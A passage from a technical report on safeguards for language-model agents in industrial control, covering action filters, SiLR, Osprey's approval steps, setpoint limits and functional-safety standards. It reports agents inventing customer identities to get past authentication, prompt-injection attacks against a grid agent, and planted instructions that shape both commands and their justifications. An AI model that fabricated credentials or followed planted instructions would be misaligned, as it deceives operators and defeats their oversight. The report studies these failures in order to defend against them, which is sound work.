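The data were recordings and nobody opened a valve, so "prevented" means only that the adjusted forecast stayed below 1,000 mm. In the tenth trial, TimesFM forecast a peak of 1,119 mm, while the other two models forecast less than 970 mm. That trial counts as a prevented breach for TimesFM, although there may have been no breach to prevent. A model whose forecasts are too high can therefore score well.

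The system also rejected 16 of the language model's 24 proposals. Most of these rejections follow from the design, because the system can choose at most one of three proposals each time. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out effects such as changes in inflow and sensor delay, and suggest replacing it with a calibrated simulator.

### Checking a filter that a model helped to write

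With a filter, engineers trust the component that approves or rejects each action instead of the agent that proposes it. If that component is a learned model, they have to ask whether they can check its decisions before relying on them.

| Filter | Source of the verdict | Can engineers inspect it before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Rules written by people | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | A formula drafted by a model and verified by engineers | Yes |
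| Rafy | Network equations and limits | Yes |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Constraints written by a model while the robot runs | Only the general rules and the code that enforces the constraints |
| Gopali and colleagues | A learned forecast and a fixed formula | Only the formula |

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write their rules. Its rules stopped 87% of risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the household robots, Wang and colleagues report 96% precision and 71% recall. By the usual definitions, 96% of the actions the rules stopped were hazardous, and the rules missed 29% of the hazardous actions. Elsewhere they give 96% as the share of hazardous cases stopped, so the true miss rate is unclear.

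The mistakes are easier to interpret. When o1 was asked to prevent harm from pouring liquids, it banned all pouring, including watering plants. A rule about heating objects on a stove missed a kettle filled with wine. A driving rule for fog and rain limited speed only in the fast lane. A reviewer could find each of these errors by reading the rule or trying a few cases. Once corrected, the rule would be unchanging code that engineers could check with a model checker, like any other part of the PLC program.

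Nobody can review a constraint that a model writes seconds before it takes effect. One way to limit the damage is to let such constraints add restrictions but never remove them:

allow = fixed rules allow AND model-written rules allow

No constraint written by the model could permit something that the fixed rules forbid. On the tank, the fixed rules would still block heating beyond the limit, whatever the model wrote about cleaning permits. A wrong constraint from the model could stop a batch, and a missing one would leave the plant with only its fixed rules.

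Engineers can check a learned forecaster by comparing its forecasts with what the plant does after each approved command, but a refused command has no outcome to compare. If a forecaster always overestimates the effect of opening the inlet valve, the filter will refuse most requests to open it, and engineers will see little evidence of the error. They would have to test some refused commands on a simulator, or on the real tank at a level where a mistake does no harm.

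### The cost of refusing too much

An agent that can't finish its work after a refusal may be safe but of little use. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that handled simulated airline and retail requests. Before each action, a second call to the same language model checked whether the action followed company policy. If it didn't, the agent could try again.

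The checks intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After the checks refused at least one action, the agents completed the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. The extra calls also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

Many violations came from agents that invented a customer's identity to get past an authentication step. An agent controlling the tank might invent a work-order number, so the filter must look the number up in the plant's records instead of only checking its format. In the experiment, the system also accepted an agent's last proposal after three refusals so that the trial could continue. A plant's filter must never do that, because an agent could then get any command through by repeating it.

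These results are weak evidence about industrial agents. The researchers used two small models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and the checker was a language model that could mistakenly refuse good actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates the certainty of the finding as "Very Low" because nobody has replicated it independently.

The survey recommends judging whole plans as well as single actions. For the tank, the filter could simulate filling, heating and draining, and refuse an impossible batch before any ingredients go in. It would still need to check each command before it runs.

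### When the plant already breaks a limit

A filter that accepts a command only if every limit would be met afterward can block the commands needed to bring a plant back within its limits. Suppose the tank's current product must stay below 80% full and 65 °C, well inside the tank's own safety limits. The tank has drifted to 84% and 69 °C with the heater on, and the agent can send only one command at a time. The filter would reject "heater off" because the level would still be too high, and "open drain" because the temperature would still be too high, so the heater would stay on.

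Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, designed a filter for this situation and tested it mainly on a simulated power grid with overloaded lines. The filter runs each proposal on a copy of the simulator. It accepts the proposal if

- every limit broken afterwards was already broken before, and
- no existing violation grows beyond a small tolerance.

If σᵢ is the size of violation i now and σᵢ′ its size after the command, the second condition is

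σᵢ′ ≤ max(1.05·σᵢ, σᵢ + 0.001)

For the tank, the filter would allow "heater off" even though the level is still too high, provided the element holds no extra heat. "Open drain" could then follow.

#### Why a total score fails

SiLR limits how much each violation can grow, whereas a simpler filter would accept any command that lowers the total. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, and a command would change the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The simpler filter would accept the command because the total falls from 20 to 19.1, even though one overload almost doubles. SiLR would reject the command because a violation of 10 may grow to at most 10.5.

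Using the largest violation as the score would stop that command but allow others, such as one that changes the overloads on two lines from (2, 0) to (0.9, 0.9). The largest overload falls, but a second line is now overloaded. Counting the overloaded lines before comparing the sizes of the overloads would stop that change but allow the reverse, which more than doubles the overload on the first line. Zhou and colleagues prove that no single score solves the problem. Any score must rank one of these two states above the other or rank them as equal, so it allows a move in at least one direction, while SiLR's rule forbids both.

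An operator might reasonably accept a slight overload on one line to relieve a dangerous one on another. SiLR would block that action, even if it were the only way to recover. The researchers looked for cases where this would prevent recovery in 689 simulated states that broke both voltage and line limits, and found a sequence of commands that SiLR would allow in every state. They had selected states from which recovery was possible, all on the same grid, so SiLR could still prevent recovery at other plants.

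#### Recoveries, unsafe actions and attacks

The agent had eight steps to bring the grid back within its limits and could make up to three proposals per step. Zhou and colleagues first ran three scenarios seven times each, then 24 scenarios five times each.

| Filter | Recoveries in 21 runs | Recoveries in 120 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only full recovery | 0 | 0 |
| Best total-score filter | 9 | 96 |
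| Forbids new violations only | 20 | 113 |
| SiLR | 21 | 120 |

Without a filter, the agent recovered in one of the 21 runs. Refusals helped here because each one made the agent try something else from the same state. The total-score filter often accepted a command that improved the total but led to a state where the agent made no further progress. When the researchers started a conventional optimiser from one of these states, it recovered fully, so the grid was still recoverable. The agents that Sah and colleagues tested did much worse after refusals, but they had to negotiate with a simulated customer, whereas this agent only had to find better settings.

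Forbidding new violations accounts for most of the improvement over the total score, but the limit on growth matters more for safety. For states that broke both voltage and line limits, the researchers listed 42,410 physically unsafe actions. Filters based on a single score would have allowed 41% to 54% of them, a filter that only forbade new violations would have allowed 63%, and SiLR would have allowed none. The researchers assembled this list to compare filters, so the percentages don't show how often an agent would propose such actions.

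In another 60 runs, an attacker controlled the model's instructions and could add false readings to its input. None of the attacks succeeded, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate at about 6%. The filter took its readings from the simulator, so false readings in the model's input couldn't affect which actions the filter blocked.

An attack counted as successful only if it left the grid worse off than doing nothing would have, or if the system reported a recovery that hadn't happened. Some attacks instructed the model to make tiny changes that never solved the problem. SiLR accepts such changes because they do no harm, but the grid stays overloaded. A plant would need a deadline after which a fallback controller takes over.

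The tolerance can also compound. If a violation grows by 5% at each step, it will be about 1.5 times as large after eight steps and about 130 times after 100. Comparing each violation with its size at the start, instead of at the previous step, would prevent this.

#### An exact simulator and a small grid

These results depend on a simulator that was always right. The filter tested each command on an exact copy of the program that simulated the grid, a small test network called ANM6-Easy. Rafy's filter released 30% of unsafe commands when the real line limits were 20% lower than the ones it used, and SiLR has no special protection against that kind of error. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on simulated buildings with batteries, where the filter's predictions were also exact and recoveries ranged from 10 to 15 out of 15 depending on the language model.

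The grid simulator also calculates only the settled result of each command, not the changes before it. Those changes matter on a plant with delayed effects. For example, a hot element keeps warming a tank after the command "heater off", so a filter that refused any command with a predicted peak above the current temperature would refuse the right one. On such a plant, the filter should compare the predicted outcome of the command with what would happen if the agent did nothing.

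A conventional optimiser could recover from all 24 scenarios, so a plant with such an accurate simulator could use the optimiser instead of a language model to plan the recovery. The language model would be more useful when the simulator leaves something out, for example when a technician has noted that the drain valve is stuck. But the filter uses the same simulator, so it would predict that opening the drain lowers the level and would approve a command that does nothing.

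## Limiting the model's role: advice, setpoints and code

Limiting what a model can do reduces what a filter has to check. If the tank's agent can only write messages to the operator, it can't send a dangerous valve command, so no filter is needed to catch one. If it can also choose a temperature setpoint, the filter has one number to check. Limiting the role is therefore itself a safeguard, provided that ordinary code or a missing connection enforces the limit. An instruction in the prompt isn't enough, because it relies on the model to follow it.

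### Three levels of authority

Misra and colleagues define three levels of authority in ADMITBench.

| Level | What the model may do | On the mixing tank |
|---|---|---|
| A0: advisory | Explain, set priorities, recommend checks, suggest calling someone | Tell the operator that the thermometer seems to be drifting |
| A1: supervised | Propose limited corrections for a person to approve, once the procedure allows them | Propose lowering the setpoint from 65 to 60 °C, and wait |
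| A2: constrained autonomous | Propose actions from a fixed vocabulary within a set operating range | Choose any setpoint from 55 to 65 °C, which fixed code checks and applies |

Whether a proposal is acceptable can depend on the role the model is allowed. For example, a command to lower the setpoint to 60 °C may be technically right, but a model limited to giving advice exceeds its role by issuing it.

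The model's authority can shrink during an incident, for example when the evidence becomes unreliable, but the model cannot gain authority by requesting more. On the tank, fixed code could move the agent from A2 to A0 whenever two thermometers disagree by more than 2 °C, and only a person could move it back. An attacker would then gain nothing by planting a message about an emergency. The disadvantage is that the operator loses the agent's help with the setpoint just when the plant is in trouble.

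A plant can also divide authority among several agents. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called APEXA at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois. Fixed code uses the keywords in each request to send it to one of five specialist agents, each of which has only the tools for its own job. The agent that moves motors has no tool for overwriting files, so no prompt can make it overwrite one.

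Advice can still cause harm if somebody acts on it. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) confines the model to a monitoring layer that observes the plant and proposes actions, while fixed code in other layers makes the safety-critical decisions. The code compares each proposal with the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, the drawing that shows how pipes, valves and sensors connect. It checks whether the equipment exists, whether anyone can operate it, whether the action fits the position the equipment takes when it fails, and what the action would affect downstream.

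Schall tested this code on 43 specially written proposals, and it caught every fault it was designed to catch. In a further 50 runs, language models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of cases, depending on the scenario. The code again caught every proposal that was structurally invalid or on a list of forbidden actions. However, the scenarios were synthetic. The code might also accept a proposal to hold the tank at 60 °C when the product needs 55 °C, because the proposal refers to real equipment and may not break any rule on the list.

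### Osprey at the Advanced Light Source

The best-documented case of supervised action comes from the Advanced Light Source (ALS), a particle accelerator at Berkeley Lab in California that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) write that the ALS control system has over 230,000 variables and that any interruption of the beam causes a delay of at least half an hour. Their agent runs on Osprey, a software framework for connecting language models to control systems.

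In the published example, a user asked for a test of the insertion devices, magnets with an adjustable gap that tunes the X-rays. The agent was to move each device from its widest gap to its narrowest and back, measuring the height of the beam at 30 points along the way. The test would reveal hysteresis, meaning that the beam size at a given gap depends on the direction of travel. Osprey handled the request as follows:

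1. A model condensed the conversation into a task description, and Osprey selected the tools relevant to it.
2. A model wrote a complete plan, listing every step and its inputs, before calling any tool.
3. A search agent found the names of the control variables in a database of about 10,000.
4. Osprey fetched three days of past gap values, and generated code found the widest and narrowest gap for each device.
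5. A model wrote the script for the test. Software scanned the script for risky patterns, and an operator had to approve it before it could write to the machine.
6. The script ran in a container, an isolated environment with restricted access to the control system.
7. Another generated script plotted the results, which showed no significant hysteresis.

Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) explain in *Osprey* that the agent plans first because one that decides step by step can lose track of its goal and offers few natural points for a person to intervene before it does something harmful. With a complete plan, the operator can edit or reject a step before any equipment moves.

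The agent saved preparation time. Hellert and colleagues estimate that an expert would have needed several hours to write and debug the scripts, whereas the agent needed a few minutes. They call this a speedup of two orders of magnitude. The experiment itself still took about an hour, so if preparation fell from three hours to three minutes, the whole job became about four times as fast. The comparison covers only one task, and the manual time is an estimate. It also doesn't measure safety, because it doesn't show how often the agent wrote a faulty script or how often an operator caught one.

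By May 2026, Hellert, Martino and colleagues had replaced much of Osprey. *Status of Osprey* reports that they use a commercial coding agent, currently Claude Code, instead of their own planning software, and that each facility can choose among models from more than ten providers. The facility still controls the operator's screen, the safety checks and the connections to the hardware. This arrangement suits a plant whose equipment will outlast many models, because the checks don't depend on which model the facility uses.

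A command now passes through an automatic scan of the code, an operator's approval, a list of permitted control variables, limits on the value of each, and an isolated environment. Hellert (2026), in *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control*, adds limits on how often the agent may write. The same checks on the mixing tank would stop some errors and miss others:

| Check | Would stop | Could let through |
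|---|---|---|
| Scan of the code | A script that deletes files | A tidy script with the wrong setpoint |
| Operator's approval | 88 °C for a product that needs 60 °C | The same value, on a busy night |
| Allowlist of variables | A write to the SIS trip limit | Any write to the temperature setpoint |
| Value limits | 92 °C | 88 °C |
| Rate limit | Switching the heater every second | One badly timed command |
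| Isolated environment | A script that contacts the PLC directly | Anything the other checks have passed |

Only the operator, among these checks, can take into account what is in the tank. The interlocks and the SIS therefore remain necessary.

Seven accelerator facilities of the US Department of Energy have deployed Osprey, and Berkeley Lab reports that fusion laboratories and observatories are adopting it. At LCLS, an X-ray laser in California, Osprey set up an optimisation routine that substantially increased the intensity of the laser's pulses in live operation. At Fermilab, near Chicago, it compared an explanation from an old logbook entry with live readings, which needed no write access, and found within minutes that the two were inconsistent. The laboratory's experts confirmed the finding.

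The Advanced Photon Source has been more restrictive. Its accelerator has a single control system with a few million variables, on which every experimental station depends, so engineers can't confine an agent to one isolated part. Du and colleagues report that most of the deployment there is read-only, and that the agent acts on the machine only in well-defined measurements. In one, it runs an existing routine from start to finish without writing any of the control logic. Osprey does not yet arbitrate between agents controlling the same equipment, so on the tank, one agent might raise the setpoint to finish a batch sooner while another lowers it to save energy.

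A system can also end up without an approval step because of a misunderstanding about which component should provide it. The same facility has a tool server, BAIT MCP, that lets agents operate instruments at many of its experimental stations. The server rejects a write while a scan is running, because both need the same execution slot, but it has no approval step. Its designers left approval to the agent software, which the operator interacts with. Du and colleagues warn that agent software without an approval step will move hardware with no review. In the 2025 version of Osprey, operators could change the approval settings with a typed command while the system was running. A plant that relies on approval should enforce it in a place where neither the agent nor a hurried operator can switch it off.

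### What an operator's approval can catch

An operator may have information that no filter has, for example that a customer has changed an order or that a colleague is about to clean the tank. Operator approval is therefore a good defence against a command that is well formed and permitted but wrong. Its effectiveness depends on how carefully operators review requests, how many they get and how quickly they must answer.

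People who supervise a system that is nearly always right tend to accept its suggestions without checking them, which is known as automation bias. As an invented example, suppose one proposal in 200 is bad and an operator reviews 30 per shift. A bad one then arrives about every seven shifts, and an operator who approved everything would be right 99.5% of the time. If a careful operator catches 80% of the bad proposals, one gets through about every 33 shifts. If habit lowers that to 40%, one gets through about every 11. Published accounts of Osprey don't include real rates. A plant could measure its operators' catch rate by occasionally inserting a bad proposal that fixed code would block even if the operator approved it, as airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

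Workload sets a firmer limit on operator approval. An agent that proposes a change every ten seconds makes 2,880 proposals in an eight-hour shift, but an operator who spends one minute on each and does nothing else can review only 480. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of them. It recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen by the action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing this requirement only once an agent has proved reliable. On the tank, the operator could approve a range of 55–65 °C once per batch and let the agent move within it. The agent's role would then change from supervised to constrained autonomous, so the range has to be safe without anyone watching.

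Reviewing a script is harder than reviewing a number. The test at the ALS changed each device's gap about 60 times, 30 in each direction, and an operator who approves such a script approves all the changes together. A mistake in a loop or a unit may be hard to see in the code. A list of the commands the script sends when run on a simulator would be easier to check.

The tank's temperature may also change while the operator is deciding. At 81 °C, another minute at full power is safe. If the operator takes two minutes to answer and the heater stays on, the tank reaches 85 °C, and another minute at full power would take it to 93 °C once the element has given off its stored heat. Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a specific target, a specific change and the conditions under which it is valid. For the tank, an approval could expire after 30 seconds or as soon as the temperature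 passed 82 °C, and switching the heater off should need no approval.

If the model writes the summary that the operator reads before approving a command, a planted instruction could shape both the command and its justification. Fixed code should instead display the exact command, the current reading, the product's normal setpoint and the document that prompted the change. An operator who sees "60 → 88 °C, source: contractor's report" has a reasonable chance of stopping the attack that passed every automatic check on the tank.

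### A slow model above a fast controller

Operators can approve a setpoint every few minutes, but they cannot approve changes to heater power ten times a second. The model can instead choose only the setpoints and leave the fast decisions to a conventional controller, which also makes it possible to calculate the effect of the model's errors. Du and Chan analyse this arrangement, in which the controller follows each setpoint for the seconds or minutes until the model supplies the next one.

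If the model sets 65 °C when 60 °C would be right, its error δ is 5 °C, and the tank's rule of 4% of full power per degree raises the heater's power by 20 percentage points. Full power warms the tank by 2 °C a minute, so 20 points warm it by an extra 0.4 °C a minute at first. The extra heating then shrinks as the tank approaches the wrong setpoint. Leaving aside the heat stored in the element, and assuming that the heater has power to spare, the tank's deviation after t minutes is

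y(t) = δ · (1 − e^(−0.08t))

The 0.08 is 4% multiplied by 2 °C. After ten minutes the tank is 2.8 °C too hot, and after an hour almost the full 5 °C. A model that corrects itself after ten minutes therefore does about half the damage of one that waits an hour.

If the model keeps making errors, but none larger than D, the deviation obeys

|y(t)| ≤ |y(0)| · e^(−0.08t) + D

The effect of any initial deviation fades, and the remaining deviation is never larger than the model's largest error, D. Control engineers call this input-to-state stability. It is a property of the tank and its conventional controller, so the only thing engineers need to know about the model to prove it is a value for D.

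#### Where the bound comes from

The model itself doesn't guarantee any value of D, and even a reliable estimate of how rarely it makes large errors would be a weak basis for protecting a plant. Suppose each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong by more than 5 °C, and the model makes one every ten minutes. In an eight-hour shift it makes 48, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one large error is

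1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 38%

Engineers would also need about 300 test decisions without a large error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%.

A limit on the setpoint gives D directly. If fixed code accepts only values from 55 to 65 °C and the right value is 60 °C, the setpoint can be wrong by at most 5 °C, whatever the model writes. If the right value is 55 °C, it can be wrong by up to 10 °C. A narrower range gives a tighter bound. The model must not be able to change the range, just as it must not be able to change a monitor's trip limit.

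The code should refuse a value outside the permitted range instead of replacing it with the nearest permitted one. If the tank is correctly set to 60 °C and the model writes 88, replacing the value would change the setpoint to 65 °C, the upper limit, while refusing it would leave the setpoint at 60 °C. The drawback of a limit is that the agent can't make a legitimate change to 70 °C without a person's involvement.

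The calculation also assumes that the model can change only the setpoint. Du and Chan allow for models that adjust a controller's constants, its operating mode or its constraints. If a model changed the tank's constant from 4% to −4%, the controller would add heat whenever the tank was above its setpoint, and even a perfect limit on the setpoint wouldn't help. Engineers would have to limit every parameter the model can change and prove that the loop is stable for every permitted combination.

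Designers can also choose whether the plant calls the model at fixed intervals or only when a measurement has moved by a set amount since the last decision. On the tank, calling the model after every 2 °C of change would save many calls while the temperature is steady. But a drift that stays within 2 °C would go unreviewed, so a maximum interval between calls is still worth having.

### Language models compared with PID control

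A language model can also take over the fast loop. Vyas and Mercangöz used one to control two laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of the heaters throughout. PID control had the smaller error in every comparison, but the difference was fairly small on the real heaters, and Vyas and Mercangöz describe the model's performance as similar to PID's.

| Controller | Average error on real heaters | Average error in simulation |
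|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | Not tested | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | Not tested | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Not tested | 2.12 |

The errors are in degrees, weighted by time. GPT-3.5's error was 35% larger than PID's on the real heaters and about three times as large in simulation. A checking step also improved the models' results, and it sent GPT-3.5's proposals back 59 times on the real heaters.

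Decisions on the real heaters took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds. The heaters kept warming or cooling during that time, so the readings no longer matched what the model had predicted. This led to more revisions and longer delays. The simulation avoided the problem by pausing the heaters while the model worked. By comparison, a PID controller computes its output in a fraction of a PLC's scan.

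Some errors came from bad physics. In one case the model gave both heaters the same power although one was already hotter. In another it ignored heat loss. When it predicted a temperature over 30 seconds, it treated the whole period as a single step, and its prediction was 3.3 degrees too high. Between the third second and the thirtieth, the true temperature rose by about half a degree, while the predicted temperature rose by 3.7 degrees.

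All these models are old, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes. But if PID already controls a loop well, replacing its one-line formula with a language model gains little.

The models did better at planning. Vyas and Mercangöz gave them maps of a plant's operating states and asked for a route from a fault back to normal operation. With up to five corrections from a checker, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found a valid route every time, while Llama 3.2 succeeded on only 30% of the largest maps. A standard search algorithm would find the shortest route on any such map. A language model is more useful when there is no map and the information is spread across procedures, logs and notes.

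### Programs that a model writes and engineers freeze

A model can also write the control program before the plant starts. In *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), language models write a PLC program from a request in ordinary language and then verify it. One agent looks up relevant manuals and examples, and another draws up several plans and ranks them. A coding agent turns the best plan into a program in structured text, a standard language for PLCs. A compiler checks the syntax, and a model checker tests the program against formal requirements. If either finds a fault, a debugging agent suggests a correction and the coding agent tries again. After a set number of failures, the system tries the next plan.

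According to Liu and colleagues, an earlier system, LLM4PLC, checked the design but not the finished code. They report that Agents4PLC performed significantly better than earlier methods on their benchmark, for which people wrote and checked the formal requirements. Du and Chan list Spec2Control as another system that makes verification part of writing the code. They also describe LLM+P, in which the model only translates a problem into formal terms and a conventional solver works out the plan.

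The success rate of such a system matters less for safety than that of an agent controlling a plant live. If the model fails to write a program that passes, the old program keeps running and the engineers have lost some time. If it succeeds, they can review the program, record its hash, load it into the PLC and disconnect the model. For the mixing tank, they could again list the program's entire behaviour in 64 rows, which they could not do for the model that wrote it.

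A proof shows only that the program meets the stated requirement, and a faulty program may meet it too. Liu and colleagues give the example of a program that turns on a light when button 1 is pressed and button 2 is not. The checked requirement is that the light must be on in that case, which a program that left the light on permanently would also satisfy. On the tank, a program that never opens the valve would satisfy the requirement "whenever the level is at 95%, the valve is shut". The engineers also have to require that the valve opens when the run switch is on, the heater is uncovered and the level is below 95%.

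If one model writes both the program and the requirement, it can make the same mistake in both, and the checker will find that they agree. For example, if the model misreads a tank's level limit as 98%, the checker could prove that the program meets that limit even though the tank can overflow. When people write the code, having separate teams write the programs and the requirements already guards against this. With a model, a person who knows the plant should at least write or approve the requirements, which are usually much shorter than the program.

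The scripts at the ALS fall between this approach and live control. A model writes each script for a single use, and software and an operator inspect it, but nobody proves that it meets a formal requirement. Skipping the proof is reasonable for a supervised, one-time experiment with limits on every variable, but a program that will fill and heat a tank thousands of times justifies the extra work.

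A frozen program cannot adapt. If a technician writes that the drain valve is stuck, a live agent could read the note and stop planning to drain the tank, but the frozen program would still send the command to open the valve. The engineers could have the model write a new version, but they would have to verify, test and authorise it like any other change.

One compromise is to fix several programs in advance and let the model choose among them, as the Advanced Photon Source does when its agent runs an existing measurement routine. The tank might have verified programs for filling, heating and cleaning. The model could read the technician's note and decide not to start cleaning, but it could not operate the valve in a new way. Engineers would still have to check all six transitions between programs, since the tank might be empty if heating started straight after cleaning.

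### Running the plant without the model

A plant may lose its model because the network fails, the vendor withdraws it or an operator suspects an attack. The effect depends on the model's role. If the model wrote a control program that was then frozen, the program keeps running, and the loss affects engineers only when they want to change it. If the model chose setpoints, the last one stays in effect and an operator can enter the next one. If the model controlled the valve and the heater directly, someone has to operate both by hand or switch to a fallback controller.

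Many plants are poorly prepared to run by hand. In a 2023 survey by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running their industrial systems in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. Practising a plan for an afternoon may not be enough, because almost a fifth of industrial incidents in the 2025 edition of the survey, cited in Hoffman's *Don't Just Detect, Restore*, took more than a month to remedy. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, makes recommendations to the US government in three areas, including resilience during disruption.

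These figures cover cyber incidents in general, not the loss of an AI model. But a plant that suspects someone has been inserting instructions into its agent's documents might have to keep the agent disconnected until investigators have found them all. Operators who have spent a year approving the agent's setpoints may by then have little practice choosing their own. The plant can preserve the skill by having them run the tank without the agent for one shift a month and recording how the batches turn out.

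## What standards and regulators accept as evidence of safety

A plant that has restricted its agent and added filters and monitors may still have to convince an inspector, an insurer or a certification body that the tank is safe. With conventional controllers, engineers usually do this by showing that they followed a recognised standard. The IET, a British engineering institution, says in its guidance *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system operates deterministically and safely across all its functions. The methods for building AI are very different from those in the standards, so engineers need another kind of argument. In the UK they may argue from first principles where no suitable standard exists, but the IET notes that there is no agreed good practice for AI yet.

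### Random faults and design faults

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems, such as the SIS, working correctly. Its main international standard is IEC 61508, and the process industries have their own standard based on it, IEC 61511. Both treat random hardware failures differently from systematic failures.

A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks. For example, a relay in the tank's SIS may stick after some years and leave the heater on. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but a manufacturer can count failures across thousands of relays and work out a rate. Adding a second relay lowers the risk, because two relays rarely stick at the same time.

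A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the manufacturing or the procedures, and it recurs until someone removes that cause. If an engineer enters the trip limit as 99 °C instead of 90 °C, every SIS with that setting will let its tank overheat, and adding a second SIS with the same setting won't help. Software faults are systematic because programs don't wear out. A language model's bad commands are also systematic failures, even if its output is partly random, because their cause is in the model and every copy shares it.

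IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The hazard analysis determines which level a function needs. The standard has one scale for functions needed at most once a year and another for those needed more often or continuously. The table adds the amount of failure-free testing that would support each target with 95% confidence.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Tests without a failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Years without a failure, on one machine |
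|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 29 | Below 10⁻⁵ | 34 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 299 | Below 10⁻⁶ | 340 |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | Below 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | Below 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 |

Engineers can calculate these figures for hardware. For example, an SIS that hidden faults disable 0.1% of the time falls just short of SIL 3. They generally can't do the same for software. The draft third edition of the standard's software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Engineers may still claim that a function meets its target if they have met all the standard's requirements. These cover how they specify, design, review and test the software, and get stricter at higher SILs.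 A SIL 3 claim for software is therefore mostly a judgement about how people developed it.

### How much testing would be enough

If nobody can inspect a model's rules, an obvious alternative is to run it for a long time and count its failures. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λt)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million hours, engineers need a test so long that a worse system would have had at most a 5% chance of passing it:

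e^(−t/1,000,000) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3 million hours

One machine would have to run for about 340 years without a dangerous failure. One such failure would raise the requirement to about 540 years.

Running many identical tanks in parallel shortens the test, but the count has to start again whenever the model changes. Vendors tend to retire a hosted model within 18 months, so finishing in that time would take about 230 tanks.

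Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected the popular workaround of having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. The reliability calculation for such a system assumes that the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take as much testing as before. The same problem would arise if a plant had models from two vendors check each other, especially if both were trained on much the same text.

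Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a failure-free record says about the future. For someone who starts with no reason to prefer one failure rate to another, the chance that a system with t failure-free hours will survive another x hours is

t / (t + x)

If the only evidence is a year of operation without failure, the chance of a second year without failure is only one half. A higher probability requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works. Engineers have that knowledge for a PLC program with three rules, but much less of it for a language model.

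The lower levels look more achievable. SIL 2 requires only 299 successful tests if the function is rarely needed, and a simulator could run those in a day. But the tests have to resemble the situations in which the plant will need the function. Passing 300 tests on overheating tanks with working thermometers is little evidence that the model will handle a tank whose thermometer is drifting. For a model that reads text, the tests would also have to cover the documents it will meet, and an attacker can choose a document that the tests left out. Statistical testing is therefore useful for a model with a few numerical inputs, but for one that accepts any text, the result is valid only for text like that in the tests.

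### IEC 61508 and its third edition

The current edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part, dates from 2010 and lists AI only as a technique for correcting faults. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Engineers can still use a technique marked this way if they justify it to the assessor. The standard's general requirements are a larger obstacle for a language model, because they are written for programs that people write from a specification and whose parts they can trace back to it.

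The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third edition of IEC 61508. Voting on Part 1, the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, according to a tracker's entry for IEC. The 2010 edition applies until the new one is published.

The new edition will not give engineers a method for approving AI. The drafts only state their scope for AI and refer to outside guidance. They sort software into three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which are available, and no known methods would reduce the risk of class III enough. IEC's draft of Part 1 covers class I, and class II only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The Part 1 draft allows a SIL for the hardware that runs class III software but doesn't extend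 the standard to the software itself. The draft of Part 3 mentions class III without stating any conditions, which may be a drafting error.

### AI inside the safety function or outside it

The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes two main ways to combine AI with safety functions. Engineers can put AI inside the safety function, so that a model decides when to cut the heater's power, or they can let AI run the equipment and put a conventional safety function around it. The report also covers AI that helps design safety functions.

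An example in the report grades these uses by how much the AI can affect safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | On the mixing tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, which can decide automatically by using it | A model decides when the SIS trips |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model looks for faults in the SIS's sensors |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that decides automatically | A model drafts the trip program |
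| B2 | Helps to develop a function that doesn't | A model drafts the SIS's status display |
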